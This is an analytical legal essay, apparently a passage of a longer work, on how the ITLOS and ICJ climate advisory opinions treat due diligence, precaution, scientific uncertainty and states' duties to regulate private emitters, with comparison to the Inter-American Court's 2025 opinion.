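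Cheigh tries to make the term more specific by drawing on the precautionary approach and the International Law Commission's articles on prevention. On this reading, states may have to take all necessary measures even if the evidence on the probability and severity of harm is insufficient, and even if international law does not prohibit the activity. This explains when a state has to act but gives little guidance on how much it has to do.

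Cheigh's use of precaution also does not fit well with the order of the Tribunal's reasoning. The Tribunal derived the stringent standard from a high and well-documented risk, and only then added that due diligence is "also closely linked" with precaution. The standard's stringency therefore does not seem to come from precaution.

ITLOS rejected the idea that due diligence depends largely on a state's discretion or necessarily demands less effort than other obligations. Under Article 192, it required measures "as far-reaching and efficacious as possible". The most natural reading is that a stringent standard narrows the range of policies a state can defend as adequate. An ordinary standard might let a state choose the weaker of two workable policies for convenience, but under a stringent one the state would need a good reason, such as a lack of money or technical capacity.

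Some vagueness in the due diligence standard may also be useful. Tanaka (2025), in *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus*, argues that due diligence lets new scientific knowledge and environmental norms enter the Convention, which is hard to amend. Tanaka also sees a practical advantage in judging states' conduct, because it may be very difficult to prove that a particular state's emissions caused particular damage. But Tanaka accepts that the ambiguity of due diligence limits what it can achieve. States can also easily dispute such an adaptable standard.

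### Marine geoengineering and risky technologies

Some participants raised marine geoengineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the ocean to counter climate change. One proposal is to add iron to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb more carbon dioxide. Article 195 of the Convention prohibits states from moving the damage elsewhere or turning one type of pollution into another when they act against pollution. ITLOS stated that marine geoengineering would breach this article if it turned one type of pollution into another.

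The Tribunal said that geoengineering may also fall under Article 196, which requires states to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from the use of technologies under their jurisdiction or control. It noted that states had already discussed and regulated geoengineering under the treaties on dumping at sea and on biological diversity. It did not approve the practice or declare it unlawful in general.

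Surprisingly, the tribunal does not mention precaution in this passage on geoengineering. The side effects of deliberately altering the ocean are much less well understood than those of burning fossil fuels, so geoengineering would have been a good test of how precaution applies to a new technology. Article 196 shows that the Convention can apply to a technology because of how people use it, but only where that use pollutes the sea.

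### What precaution adds to settled science

The Tribunal relied on a scientific consensus to justify a stringent standard, and then required states to act even without scientific certainty. This precaution might seem unnecessary if the science is settled.

Marta Torre-Schaub argues in *Why Climate Science Matters for International Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Tribunal used the IPCC's ratings of certainty in two ways. It relied on findings with very high confidence to conclude that the consequences would be severe, and on the varying certainty of other findings to support the need for prevention and precaution.

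The findings that ITLOS cited fit this explanation. The IPCC considers it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the ocean, but it has only medium confidence that sea level rise threatens the existence of some small islands, which is the danger that matters most to the states behind the request. Precaution would prevent other governments from dismissing that danger because of its lower confidence rating. The Tribunal did not make this connection itself, so this is an interpretation.

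Cheigh's account suggests another answer, because it treats precaution as prevention expanded to cover uncertain risks as well as known ones. On this view, a court can invoke precaution against a well-established danger without implying any doubt about it. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the opinion less informative about precaution, since prevention alone would lead to the same result wherever the risk is known.

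Both answers explain why precaution could appear in the opinion, but neither shows that it changed the outcome. In discussing Article 194, ITLOS did not identify any measure that precaution alone requires. The duty to cut emissions already followed from the high, well-documented risk. Precaution serves mainly as a safeguard in case a state later disputes part of the science.

The Tribunal did not have to consider a risk that would be disastrous but is poorly documented. Under paragraph 242, a state would have to account for such a risk adequately. It is less clear whether the state would have to meet the stringent standard, because the Tribunal based that standard on harm that was both foreseeable and severe. Extreme severity might make up for a low probability, since the Tribunal's concept of risk includes both severity and probability. But the opinion offers no method for cases where experts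 cannot agree on the probability.

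## The International Court of Justice's opinion of July 2025

Fourteen months after the Tribunal's opinion, the Court explained more fully how a state's duties depend on the evidence. Much of this explanation concerns customary international law, which matters most for states that have not joined the climate treaties or may leave them.

Some participants argued that customary law had no role because the climate treaties were *lex specialis*, special rules that displace the general rules on the same subject. In the passages that IGSD reprints, the Court held that special rules displace general ones only if the two actually conflict or if the special rules were evidently meant to exclude the general ones, and it found neither. The preambles of the 1992 Framework Convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules of international law. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice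 Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, judges that the Court read the different bodies of law harmoniously. The customary duty of prevention therefore applies to greenhouse gases alongside the treaties, and the Court's main remarks on risk and uncertainty come in its discussion of that duty.

### How the Court used the science

Members of the Court met IPCC scientists on 26 November 2024, the week before the oral hearings, according to the law firm Gide. Katalin Sulyok, an international lawyer, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (2025) that the meeting took a day and that the Court did not publish the questions and answers. Sulyok doubts that science would have played such a large part in the opinion without the meeting. The opinion uses the words "science" and "scientific" 76 times in 133 pages. In the earlier *Pulp Mills* case, according to Sulyok,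 the majority avoided scientific evidence as far as it could.

The Court relied primarily on the IPCC for the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. It repeated the finding that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, with surface temperatures in 2011–2020 about 1.1°C above those of 1850–1900. It noted that atmospheric concentrations of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide are higher than at any time in at least 800,000 years. Even for basic terms such as "climate system", it gave the IPCC's definition first and then checked that the treaty definition was equivalent.

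The Court also reported the IPCC's grades of certainty. Human influence is "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, but has only "likely" increased the chance of extreme events such as heatwaves and droughts. In paragraph 137, the Court described the risk as "indisputably established", referring to its "specific character", which is that emissions from all over the world accumulate and endanger the climate system as a whole. Given these grades, the Court cannot have meant that every predicted harm is certain.

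Paragraph 278 has a similar limit. The Court found that the accumulation of greenhouse gases is already causing significant harm to the climate system, but that whether a specific harm to a particular state results from climate change must be assessed separately in each case.

The Court stated that the best available science is "currently" in the IPCC's reports, and in paragraph 284 it called them authoritative restatements of that science at the time of their publication. It therefore did not make the IPCC a permanent authority. New scientific or technological knowledge may make the standard of due diligence more demanding. The Court did not discuss whether reassuring evidence could relax the standard, although a standard that depends on risk should in principle become less demanding when evidence shows that the risk is lower.

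The Court's treatment of the 1.5°C limit shows how a scientific finding can acquire legal force. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and mentions 1.5°C as a further effort, but the Court treated 1.5°C as the parties' primary temperature goal. It did so because the parties had adopted decisions in 2021 and 2023 that favoured the lower figure, and these counted as later agreements on what the treaty means. The IPCC's findings gave governments a reason to prefer 1.5°C, but the legal goal changed because the governments agreed to it.

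Scientific evidence did not settle some of the hardest legal questions, including how to divide responsibility for emissions among states. About 58 per cent of human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, and 42 per cent came after. Sulyok recounts that Judge Yusuf stressed the Global North's large historical share and wanted each state's responsibility to reflect its cumulative emissions since 1850, while Judge Nolte stressed how much of the total is recent. Both positions were consistent with the figures. Sulyok concludes that a court should not contradict robust science, but that science alone cannot determine who has acted unlawfully. The Tribunal took much the same view when it called science crucial but not decisive.

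### When a risk counts

The Court adopted the Tribunal's 2024 test for a risk of significant harm, which combines how probable or foreseeable the harm is with how severe it would be (paragraph 275 in the United Nations text). A state must also consider the possible long-term effects of current activities.

The Court gave no formula for combining the probability of harm with its severity, and nothing in the opinion commits it to multiplying them. Multiplying would make a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 10,000 fish as serious as an even chance of killing 200. The words "or foreseeability" also suggest that a state may face a risk in the legal sense without having a number for it, since people can foresee a type of accident without knowing how often it will happen.

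Once the duty has arisen, probability and severity also affect how much a state must do. According to the Court, "the higher the probability and the seriousness of possible harm, the more demanding" the standard of conduct becomes. That is easy to apply when both are high, as with climate change, but it does not cover a very unlikely disaster or nearly certain but modest damage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, and the Court cited their commentary with approval on another point, so the Court probably would not dismiss a danger merely because it was unlikely.

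The test is also objective. In paragraph 300 the Court held that whether a significant risk exists and what due diligence requires do not depend on a state's own opinion. A government can therefore be in breach even if it sincerely believes an activity is harmless.

### Why due diligence is stringent

Due diligence normally depends on each state's circumstances, so courts do not usually set one level for all states. In paragraph 137 the Court reasoned that a general standard is possible if the overall character of the risk supports one, and that the character of the climate risk is beyond dispute. Every state contributes to the risk, though very unequally, and every state is affected. The Court described the risk as universal and urgent, and in paragraph 138 it concluded that "under these circumstances" the standard is stringent. Climate change requires a "heightened degree of vigilance and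 prevention".

The Court based this argument on what scientists know, not on precaution, and did not discuss scientific uncertainty until much later in the opinion. The Tribunal had also based its stringent standard on a well-documented danger, emphasising that the harm was foreseeable and severe. The Court added that the risk was common to all states.

It is unclear whether each of these features is necessary. The Court also applied a stringent standard to the Paris Agreement, with shorter reasons. It relied on the seriousness of the threat for the climate plans that each party must submit. Like the Tribunal, it relied on the IPCC's finding that losses grow with every increment of warming for parties' domestic measures. Universality may therefore not be essential, but the Court never applied the word "stringent" to a danger whose existence scientists still dispute.

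The Court defined the standard somewhat more fully than the Tribunal had. A party to the Paris Agreement must "do its utmost" to ensure that its climate plan reflects its highest possible ambition, and the parties' plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state therefore has less freedom in writing its plan than the Agreement's text might suggest. On the law of the sea, the Court's summary (International Court of Justice, 2025) gives a "stringent" standard for both the general duty to prevent marine pollution and the duty not to damage other states. The summary does not repeat the Tribunal's view that the standard for damage to other states can be even higher.

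Judge Xue thought the emphasis on diligence missed the main difficulty. In her view, how diligently a state prepares its national plan matters less than the basis on which the plan reflects the state's highest possible ambition. She would have judged domestic measures in the context of sustainable development and the fight against poverty. Her objection has some force, because the standard "do its utmost" gives a poor country no way to weigh a new power station against a cut in emissions. By contrast, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland argued that stringent diligence requires states to regulate so as to reduce global dependence on fossil fuels, including by phasing out production and subsidies.

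Markus Gehring argues in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the elements of due diligence follow largely from the finding that the climate risk is indisputable and universal. That seems right about the stringent level of diligence required, but doubtful about the elements. The Court listed them in paragraph 136, before it discussed the character of the risk. They include taking appropriate and, "if necessary, precautionary" measures, considering science and international standards, assessing risks, and notifying other states. The Court took most of them from older cases on river pollution, road building and seabed mining. It said they are relevant "including in the context of climate change", so they should also apply to environmental risks that are less certain and less widespread.

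### Three levels of evidence

How much a state must do depends partly on the quality of the evidence. The Court described three situations in paragraphs 283, 293 and 294 of the United Nations text. Reading them as a scale is an interpretation, since the Court did not present them as one.

| Evidence | What due diligence requires |
|---|---|
| Generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable (para. 283) | A more demanding standard of conduct for all states |
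| Reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm (para. 293) | Appropriate measures to prevent the harm |
| Plausible indications of potential risks, while the science is uncertain (paras. 293–294) | The state may not disregard the risks, and should not delay preventive action because of the uncertainty |

Suppose a factory near a state's border uses a new solvent. If scientists broadly agree that the solvent will very probably poison the neighbouring country's groundwater, the state must meet the more demanding standard. If a few careful studies show that the solvent can seep through certain soils, the state must take appropriate measures. If the only evidence is one worrying laboratory result and some unexplained fish deaths nearby, the state may not ignore it, even though nobody yet knows whether the solvent killed the fish.

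Evidence may be "reliable" before it is "generally recognised", as with a single excellent study that most scientists have not yet accepted. The highest level also requires that the harm be highly probable, so it excludes a danger that everyone agrees is real but unlikely, such as the failure of a well-built dam. The state would still owe appropriate measures, because there would be reliable evidence of that risk. If the failure would flood a city, the severity of the harm would raise the standard under paragraph 275.

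The same reasoning may apply when the evidence is weak. A state should arguably do more in response to a plausible warning of catastrophe than to an equally plausible warning of minor damage. This follows from reading paragraphs 275 and 294 together, but the Court did not draw that conclusion.

The Court uses weaker language when the evidence is weaker. States "are required to" act on reliable evidence of a risk, but under uncertainty they "should" not refrain from or delay preventive action. The Court then agreed that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk. This describes a breach of duty, which suggests that "should" is more than encouragement. The most defensible reading is that a state has a firm duty to take such indications seriously and considerable freedom in how it responds.

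It is also unclear how grave the possible harm must be before precaution is required. The Court quoted the Rio Declaration's reference to "serious or irreversible damage", but in the next paragraph it referred only to "potential risks". A cautious lawyer would assume that the harm must be at least significant, because the duty of prevention does not cover lesser harm.

Judge Nolte's declaration raises the question of when evidence is strong enough to trigger the duty of prevention. According to the Court's summary, he considered that the duty could not have applied to greenhouse gases before the second half of the 1980s, when a general understanding of the risk emerged. That view is in tension with paragraph 294, since plausible indications of a risk can exist long before it is generally understood. His dates may still be right for that period, because states adopted the Rio Declaration only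 in 1992. If a similar danger appeared today, however, a state could hardly wait for general recognition before acting.

### Precaution as a guiding principle

The Court first dealt with precaution when it set out the applicable law. In paragraph 158 it quoted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and added that states should also take such precautionary measures under the climate treaties. In paragraph 161 it concluded that precaution, sustainable development, equity and some related ideas apply as "guiding principles for the interpretation and application" of the most directly relevant rules.

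As a guiding principle, the precautionary approach applies through other rules. A court may consult it to decide what the duty of prevention required of a state, and any breach is of that duty. The Court never ruled that precaution is itself a customary rule that a state can breach.

The Court treated precaution as part of the applicable law, but only as a guide. This status falls between those of the duty to co-operate for the protection of the environment and the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution should bear its cost. The Court held that the customary character of the duty to co-operate "has been established", and pointed to state practice in support. It found that the "polluter pays" principle was not part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them.

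The Court also explained precaution less fully than the principles listed alongside it. It justified the role of sustainable development by citing that principle's "continuous and uncontested universal recognition", and it devoted several paragraphs to equity. For precaution it gave only a quotation and a reference to the Framework Convention. The Court did not say why. The judges may have been unable to agree on more, or they may have seen no need to decide the question when the evidence on climate change was so strong.

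The Court returned to precaution in paragraphs 293 and 294, as one of the elements of due diligence. It concluded that precaution, "where applicable", "guides States in the determination of the required standard of conduct" under their customary duty to prevent significant harm. The Court did not explain "where applicable". The phrase most naturally refers to the conditions of Principle 15, which are a threat of serious or irreversible damage and a lack of full scientific certainty. A state would have a weak argument that the phrase covers only precaution it has accepted by treaty, because the paragraph concerns a duty that binds all states under custom.

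### How the two opinions differ on precaution

The Tribunal had used firmer language, holding that states "must apply the precautionary approach", whereas the Court said that precaution "guides" them. But the Tribunal's requirement applies only to the parties to one Convention and to one type of pollution, while the Court's milder wording applies to a duty that every state owes, whatever treaties it has joined.

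In paragraph 294 the Court agreed with a conclusion "reached by ITLOS", citing paragraph 131 of the Seabed Chamber's 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining. A reader could easily mistake this for a reference to the Tribunal's climate opinion, which the Court cited on many other points but which sets a different test.

The Court went back to the older text, which restored the requirement of plausible indications that the Tribunal had not repeated, and left out the Tribunal's stricter demand for an adequate response. It did not explain why. It may have wanted a threshold, since without one a state would have to respond to every speculation. Leaving out adequacy probably matters less in practice, because a state must still use all the means at its disposal, and a token response to a plausible danger would hardly meet that requirement.

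The Court also quoted the Chamber's sentence about disregarding plausible risks without the preceding duty to take all appropriate measures. A government could therefore argue that plausible indications require it to pay attention to a risk, but not to do everything that might help. But paragraph 293 recommends that states not delay preventive action, and paying attention to a risk without acting on it could easily lead to delay.

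In another respect, the Court widened the Chamber's statement. It ended its quotation before the Chamber's reference to sponsoring states and completed the sentence with the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court thereby made precaution part of the general duty, so nobody now has to argue for that by analogy from mining. It gave little reasoning for this step beyond its agreement with the Chamber.

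Unlike the Tribunal, the Court repeated Principle 15's limit to "cost-effective" measures in both places where it discussed precaution. A state responding to an uncertain risk can therefore cite the Court's opinion to argue more confidently that it did not have to take a very expensive measure with little expected benefit.

In its paragraphs on precaution, the Court also did not mention the trend towards customary status that the Chamber and the Tribunal had noted.

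### Judge Charlesworth's separate opinion

According to the Court's summary of her separate opinion, Judge Charlesworth noted that the Court did not fully explore how precaution relates to prevention. She explained that the two principles complement each other and that precaution keeps "a distinct scope of application". She also connected precaution with the duty to assess environmental impacts.

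Her point exposes a difficulty in the Court's reasoning. According to paragraph 274, the duty of prevention arises only if there is a risk of significant harm. According to paragraph 294, precaution is part of the due diligence that this duty requires. Precaution therefore seems to apply only after someone has established a risk, yet it is most useful while scientists still disagree about whether the danger exists.

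One answer is that "risk" in paragraph 274 already includes a plausible but unproven risk. Paragraph 294 supports this, because the Court would have had no reason to mention plausible indications if they could never trigger the duty. The reference to foreseeability in paragraph 275 also supports it. On this reading, precaution can apply within the duty of prevention, and the Court did not need to recognise a separate rule.

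Charlesworth's approach suggests a different answer. If precaution has its own scope, it can apply to dangers that are still too uncertain for ordinary prevention, which better explains why the law has two principles. But this approach needs a legal basis, and the obvious one would be a customary rule of precaution, which the Court did not recognise. It is also the view of only one judge, although nothing in the Court's opinion contradicts it.

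The two answers lead to similar results in most cases. Under both, a state may not ignore plausible signs of serious environmental harm. They differ when the signs are still too faint to establish a foreseeable risk. In that case, the Court's own text gives a complaining state very little to rely on.

### Duties to find out, assess and notify

In paragraph 283, the Court said that due diligence requires states "to actively pursue the scientific information" they need to assess how probable and how serious the harm may be. This goes further than the Commission's 2001 commentary, which judged a state by what it ought to have known. It also removes much of the incentive a state would have to stay ignorant if it could plead ignorance.

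This duty and precaution support each other. Precaution means that uncertainty does not excuse delay, and the duty requires a state to try to reduce that uncertainty. A government that provisionally restricts an activity with uncertain risks while funding research into them would seem to meet both requirements. One that does neither would struggle to show that it had met either requirement.

The duty to seek information varies with capacity. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it properly may still have exercised due diligence even if it fails to take preventive measures. The Court based this allowance on a state's actual circumstances rather than on whether it is classed as a developing country. Like the Tribunal, it did not accept limited means as an excuse for undue delay. Judge Xue disagreed with how the Court treated development status, arguing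 that fast-growing economies should keep the same treaty obligations for as long as they are classified as developing.

States must also pursue technical co-operation and share knowledge. The Court's reason was that shared information makes it less likely that a remedy for climate change will itself cause cross-border harm.

The Court expresses the same concern in paragraph 286. It expects a state to use readily available technology that can address a risk, though cost may be a crucial factor. If the technology poses further risks, the state should use it "with prudence and caution", words the Tribunal had used in its 1999 order on southern bluefin tuna. The Court was discussing technologies that prevent or reduce environmental harm, so it did not set a general rule for dangerous inventions. It still applied the idea of precaution to a technology, which the Tribunal did not do when it discussed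 marine geoengineering.

Paragraphs 295 to 298 cover the duty to assess environmental risks. The Court set out this duty in *Pulp Mills* and extended it beyond industrial activities in a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The climate opinion describes it as an expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". A state can therefore fail in this duty by not assessing an activity's risks, even if no one has yet shown that the activity is harmful.

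Customary international law leaves the content of an assessment to each state, which must consider the size of the project and its likely effects. The Court accepted that a state might reasonably use a general procedure to assess many kinds of activity that emit greenhouse gases together. This suits a danger with countless sources, few of which matter much alone. But the Court considered it important that states also assess particularly significant projects individually, using the best available science.

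These assessments may have to cover what happens after a product leaves the site. The Court gave "possible downstream effects" as an example of what a project-level assessment might examine. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland argued that because companies produce fossil fuels to be burned, an assessment of an oil field should include the emissions from burning the oil as well as from drilling.

The duty to notify and consult other states is narrower. Under paragraph 299, due diligence "sometimes" requires a state to do so in good faith, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to work out how to prevent that harm. The Court thought consultation particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, for instance when a state changes its policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions.

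Assessment and notification are obligations separate from the duty to take preventive measures, and a state may be held responsible for breaching any one of them. In 2010, for example, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its obligations to prevent pollution. Assessment and notification are also easier to check than the adequacy of a policy, because an outsider can usually establish whether a government carried out an assessment or informed its neighbours, even if experts still disagree about the danger.

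The Court treated co-operation as a customary duty, closely linked to prevention, that applies where separate national efforts cannot deal with a risk. States must make good faith efforts to agree on suitable forms of collective action. They do not have to conclude a treaty, but their freedom to choose the form of co-operation does not justify presenting their contribution as entirely voluntary.

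## The duty to regulate private emitters

Private companies release most greenhouse gases, but the duties the two courts described belong to states. In *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Harro van Asselt, a professor of climate law, cites an estimate that 78 companies are the source of over 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions since the start of the Industrial Revolution. Both courts reached such companies indirectly, through each state's duty to regulate the companies within its jurisdiction or control. A state breaks international law if it does not make a diligent effort to regulate them.

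### Private activity under the law of the sea

The Tribunal said in paragraph 236 that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private persons or entities carry out most of the relevant activities, and it gave greenhouse gas emissions as a primary example. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) reprints the passage. The Tribunal added that it would be unreasonable to hold a diligent state responsible simply because pollution had occurred.

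In paragraph 247, the Tribunal held that "activities under their jurisdiction or control" include those of private as well as public actors. The activity must be linked to the state, but the link need not be territorial. A state's jurisdiction also covers its exclusive economic zone and continental shelf, where it has rights over offshore resources, and may cover ships and aircraft on its register. The duty can therefore extend to a private oil platform on the state's continental shelf, or to a cargo ship on its register, wherever the ship is.

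The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to adopt and enforce laws against pollution from land, from ships and through the atmosphere. The Tribunal read "enforce" broadly, to include inspections, investigations, prosecutions and court proceedings, so a state that passes a strict law on factory emissions but never inspects a factory has not fully complied. States must also monitor the effects of activities they have permitted, and their legal systems must offer prompt and adequate compensation for pollution damage by private parties under their jurisdiction.

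In *Reflections on the ITLOS Advisory Opinion*, a report of a May 2024 event at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, Ivano Alogna suggests that litigants could cite the opinion in national courts to argue that corporations have an international duty to mitigate their climate impact. The Tribunal itself placed duties only on states.

A national court can still find such a duty in its own law. A Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The court relied on the duty of care in the Dutch civil code, which it interpreted using human rights law. An appeal court later overturned the order, but accepted that companies have their own responsibility for achieving the targets of the Paris Agreement.

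### What the Court requires of regulation

The Court included private companies when it defined the scope of its task. Paragraph 95 of the United Nations text covers states' obligations concerning the acts and omissions of non-state actors "within their jurisdiction or effective control", where these lead to climate damage from emissions.

The main requirement under customary law, set out in paragraph 282, is that a state's rules regulate private as well as public operators and be accompanied by "effective enforcement and monitoring mechanisms". In *Pulp Mills*, the Court had already called for vigilance over private operators. In the climate opinion, it added that the rules should achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions. A system that recorded every company's emissions but did nothing to reduce them would probably not be enough.

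The Court found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement. Parties must pursue domestic measures reasonably capable of achieving their own climate plans, and in doing so must exercise due diligence over private activities. If a state promised to halve emissions from steelmaking, and private companies owned all its steelworks, it could not meet this duty by cutting only the government's own emissions.

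Conduct that is insignificant on its own, such as one company's emissions, can still give rise to a state's duty of prevention. The Court explains in paragraphs 276 and 277 that a risk of significant harm to the climate can arise from the combined effect of many acts by states and by private actors under their jurisdiction, even if one state's share is hard to identify.

Under this reasoning, a state cannot exempt its companies one at a time on the ground that each is small. Officials need not inspect every bakery, however. A carbon tax or a standard for commercial ovens could cover small sources together, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest plants.

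### The state's own failure

Some participants argued before the Court that states are not responsible for what private emitters do. They relied on the rules of attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as an act of the state. The conduct of a state's organs, such as its parliament, ministries and courts, always counts, but a private company's conduct usually does not.

The Court left these rules as they were. It held in paragraph 428 that states are obliged to regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence, so the relevant conduct is the state's own action or failure to act. A state may be responsible if it has not taken the measures necessary "to limit the quantity of emissions caused by private actors under its jurisdiction". The question of whether the company's conduct is attributable to the state "does not arise".

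A state that fails to regulate private emitters is like a school that leaves its chemistry laboratory unlocked. If a pupil gets in and starts a fire, the school is at fault for leaving the door unlocked, even though the pupil's act is not the school's own.

The Court supported this step with two earlier cases, *Pulp Mills* and its 1980 judgment on the hostage crisis in Tehran, where militants had seized the United States embassy. The Court held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from the initial attack, although it did not treat that attack as Iran's own act. The reasoning can therefore apply beyond climate change and the environment, wherever international law requires a state to protect others against private conduct, but someone must first show that such a duty exists.

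Van Asselt points out that the Court did not discuss exceptions in which private conduct counts as the state's. The Seabed Chamber had mentioned two in 2011, which apply when a private body has the power to act as a state organ or when the state acknowledges and adopts the body's conduct as its own. These exceptions could matter for some state-owned oil and coal companies, though state ownership alone is not normally enough. If one applied, the state would be responsible for the company's conduct as well as for its own supervision of the company.

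### Licences, subsidies and the act of emitting

In paragraph 427, its best-known passage on fossil fuels, the Court stated that a failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". It said such a failure can occur through fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies. It also emphasised that emitting greenhouse gases is not the wrongful act in itself.

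The two statements are consistent because the Court was looking for a breach of duty. A state acts wrongfully when it does less to control emissions than its obligations require. No rule of international law forbids emissions as such. The climate treaties require states to reduce them over time, which implies that some will continue for now. If every emission were wrongful, every state would be in constant breach, and there would be no legal distinction between a state cutting emissions quickly and one doing nothing.

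Licences and subsidies are useful examples because granting them is plainly an act of the state, whether a ministry permits a company to explore for oil or a parliament votes to give it a tax break. A complainant can point to a dated document and does not have to argue only from what the government failed to do.

The examples also show that the duty begins before anyone burns the fuel. A judge asked what obligations states have when companies produce fossil fuels within their jurisdiction. Most participants who replied said that the duty to protect the climate covers producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels as well as consuming them. The Court cited these replies to support its view that its task covered both production and consumption.

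However, the Court used the word "may", and it did not declare all new licences unlawful or say when one would be. A licence for a small gas field, with strict conditions and within a national plan that cuts emissions fast enough, could be compatible with due diligence, but a licence that makes the national plan unachievable would be much harder to defend.

### Example: an unregulated coal company

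Suppose a state gives a private company a thirty-year licence to mine coal and burn it in a power station. Neither the licence nor any other law limits the emissions, and officials do not measure them. A low-lying island state brings a claim before a court with jurisdiction.

The island state must show that the activity is within the other state's jurisdiction, which is easy because the mine and the power station are on that state's territory. It must also show a risk of significant harm, and it can rely on the IPCC's findings about emissions as a whole because the Court accepted that cumulative harm is enough.

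Proving a lack of due diligence is harder. The island state must identify measures that the other state had the means to take, such as capping the power station's emissions and requiring the company to report them. A court would have to consider the national system as a whole, because a carbon tax might serve the same purpose as a cap. The lack of monitoring would be more difficult to excuse, because the Court requires states to monitor as well as make rules, and without monitoring a government cannot know whether its rules work.

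If the government also licensed the project without assessing its effects on the climate, the island state could plead that as a separate breach.

The island state does not have to prove that the government directed the company or that the company broke any law. To establish a breach, it also does not have to trace damage on its own coast to this power station, or prove any damage. The Court held in paragraph 433 that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not".

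A sentence in paragraph 429 is less clear, because it describes the wrongful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system". But the Court directly addressed whether a wrongful act requires damage in paragraph 433, and in paragraph 444 it gave a failure to regulate emissions as an example of a wrongful act without mentioning damage.

Compensation requires more evidence, because the island state would have to prove its loss and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that loss and the wrongful act. Some participants argued that such a link is impossible to prove for climate damage, while others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions and divided the problem in two. Science can often show that climate change contributed to an event such as a flood, but how much of the damage is due to a particular state must be decided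 on the evidence in each case.

In this example, the wrongful act is the failure to regulate, so causation should be traced from that failure. If a reasonable limit would have cut the power station's emissions by a third, the claim would seem to cover only the effects of that third. The Court did not say this explicitly, but it follows from its account of the wrongful act. The effect of a single power station would be tiny and very difficult to prove, so a claim for compensation would be more realistic if it challenged a state's whole policy on emissions.

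The licensing state could raise several defences:

- **Lack of capacity.** The Court's allowance for states with few resources would be a weak defence here, because a government able to issue a thirty-year licence could presumably have written a reporting condition into it.
- **Other effective measures.** The government could show that its climate policy as a whole was diligent, for instance because it was closing older plants faster than this one added emissions. Foster draws attention to the Court's remark that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with custom as well. This is probably the best defence, but without monitoring the government would struggle to prove the facts behind it.
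- **Misconduct by the company.** If the government had set a limit and inspected the plant properly, and the company had falsified its readings, the state would probably not be responsible for the excess. That defence is unavailable here because there was no limit to exceed.

Arguing that many other countries also emit would not help the state. In paragraph 431, the Court said that an injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act has resulted in climate damage.

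If the claim succeeded, the state would have to end the breach and comply with its duty in future. In paragraph 447, the Court said that this may require a state to revoke the administrative or legislative measures that constitute the wrongful act. If granting the licence was itself the breach, the state would have to revoke it. If the breach was only the failure to impose a limit and monitoring, the state could presumably correct it by adding both, and the company could continue to operate under them.

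### The Inter-American Court's opinion

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights described in much more detail what states must require of companies. It adopted advisory opinion OC-32/25 on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July, about three weeks before the International Court of Justice gave its own. The opinion mainly interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty to which the United States and Canada are not parties, so its detailed duties do not automatically apply to states elsewhere.

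In the text that Hunter and colleagues reprint, the Inter-American Court held that a state must regulate, supervise and monitor private activities that endanger human rights. Under paragraph 347, states must adopt laws that require companies to investigate and address their effects on human rights and the environment, including the climate, across their whole value chain, from suppliers to customers. The laws must also require companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions along that chain and take measures to reduce them. States must also discourage greenwashing (misleading publicity about a company's environmental record) and undue corporate influence over politics and regulation.

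The company's own investigation is also called due diligence, but it is a separate duty from the state's. The state meets its duty partly by requiring companies to carry out these investigations. Under paragraph 348, a company's obligations should suit its size, sector and operating context.

The Inter-American Court also specified how states must supervise emitters. At a minimum, states must monitor cement production, agro-industry, and the exploration, extraction, transport and processing of fossil fuels. The supervisory bodies must be strong and independent, with enough staff and technical skill, and the system must be able to investigate and punish companies that break the rules. Before a state approves a project, independent experts supervised by the state must assess its effects on the climate. States must also make public finance for emitting activities conditional on strict compliance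 with national climate rules.

The Inter-American Court required states to supervise companies with large current and past emissions more strictly than other companies. It reasoned that some companies "bear greater responsibility" because of the risk their activities create (paragraph 350, quoted in Van Asselt).

The Inter-American Court also treated precaution as a firm duty. Under paragraph 226 of its opinion, a state must ordinarily act against a "real and immediate risk" to people's rights if it knows or should know of the risk and has a reasonable possibility of preventing it. Paragraph 228 adds the precautionary principle to this duty of prevention, and paragraph 229 requires states to take "effective" measures against severe or irreversible environmental damage "even in the absence of scientific certainty". The court based this requirement partly on due diligence and partly on the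 *pro persona* principle, under which a court interprets human rights law in the way that best protects people.

The same paragraph expressly applies precaution to private conduct. A state has obligations when it knows, or should know, that the acts of private individuals may create a risk of severe and irreversible damage within or outside its territory. The International Court of Justice reached a similar result by making precaution part of a duty that covers private activities, but it did not mention private actors in its paragraphs on precaution.

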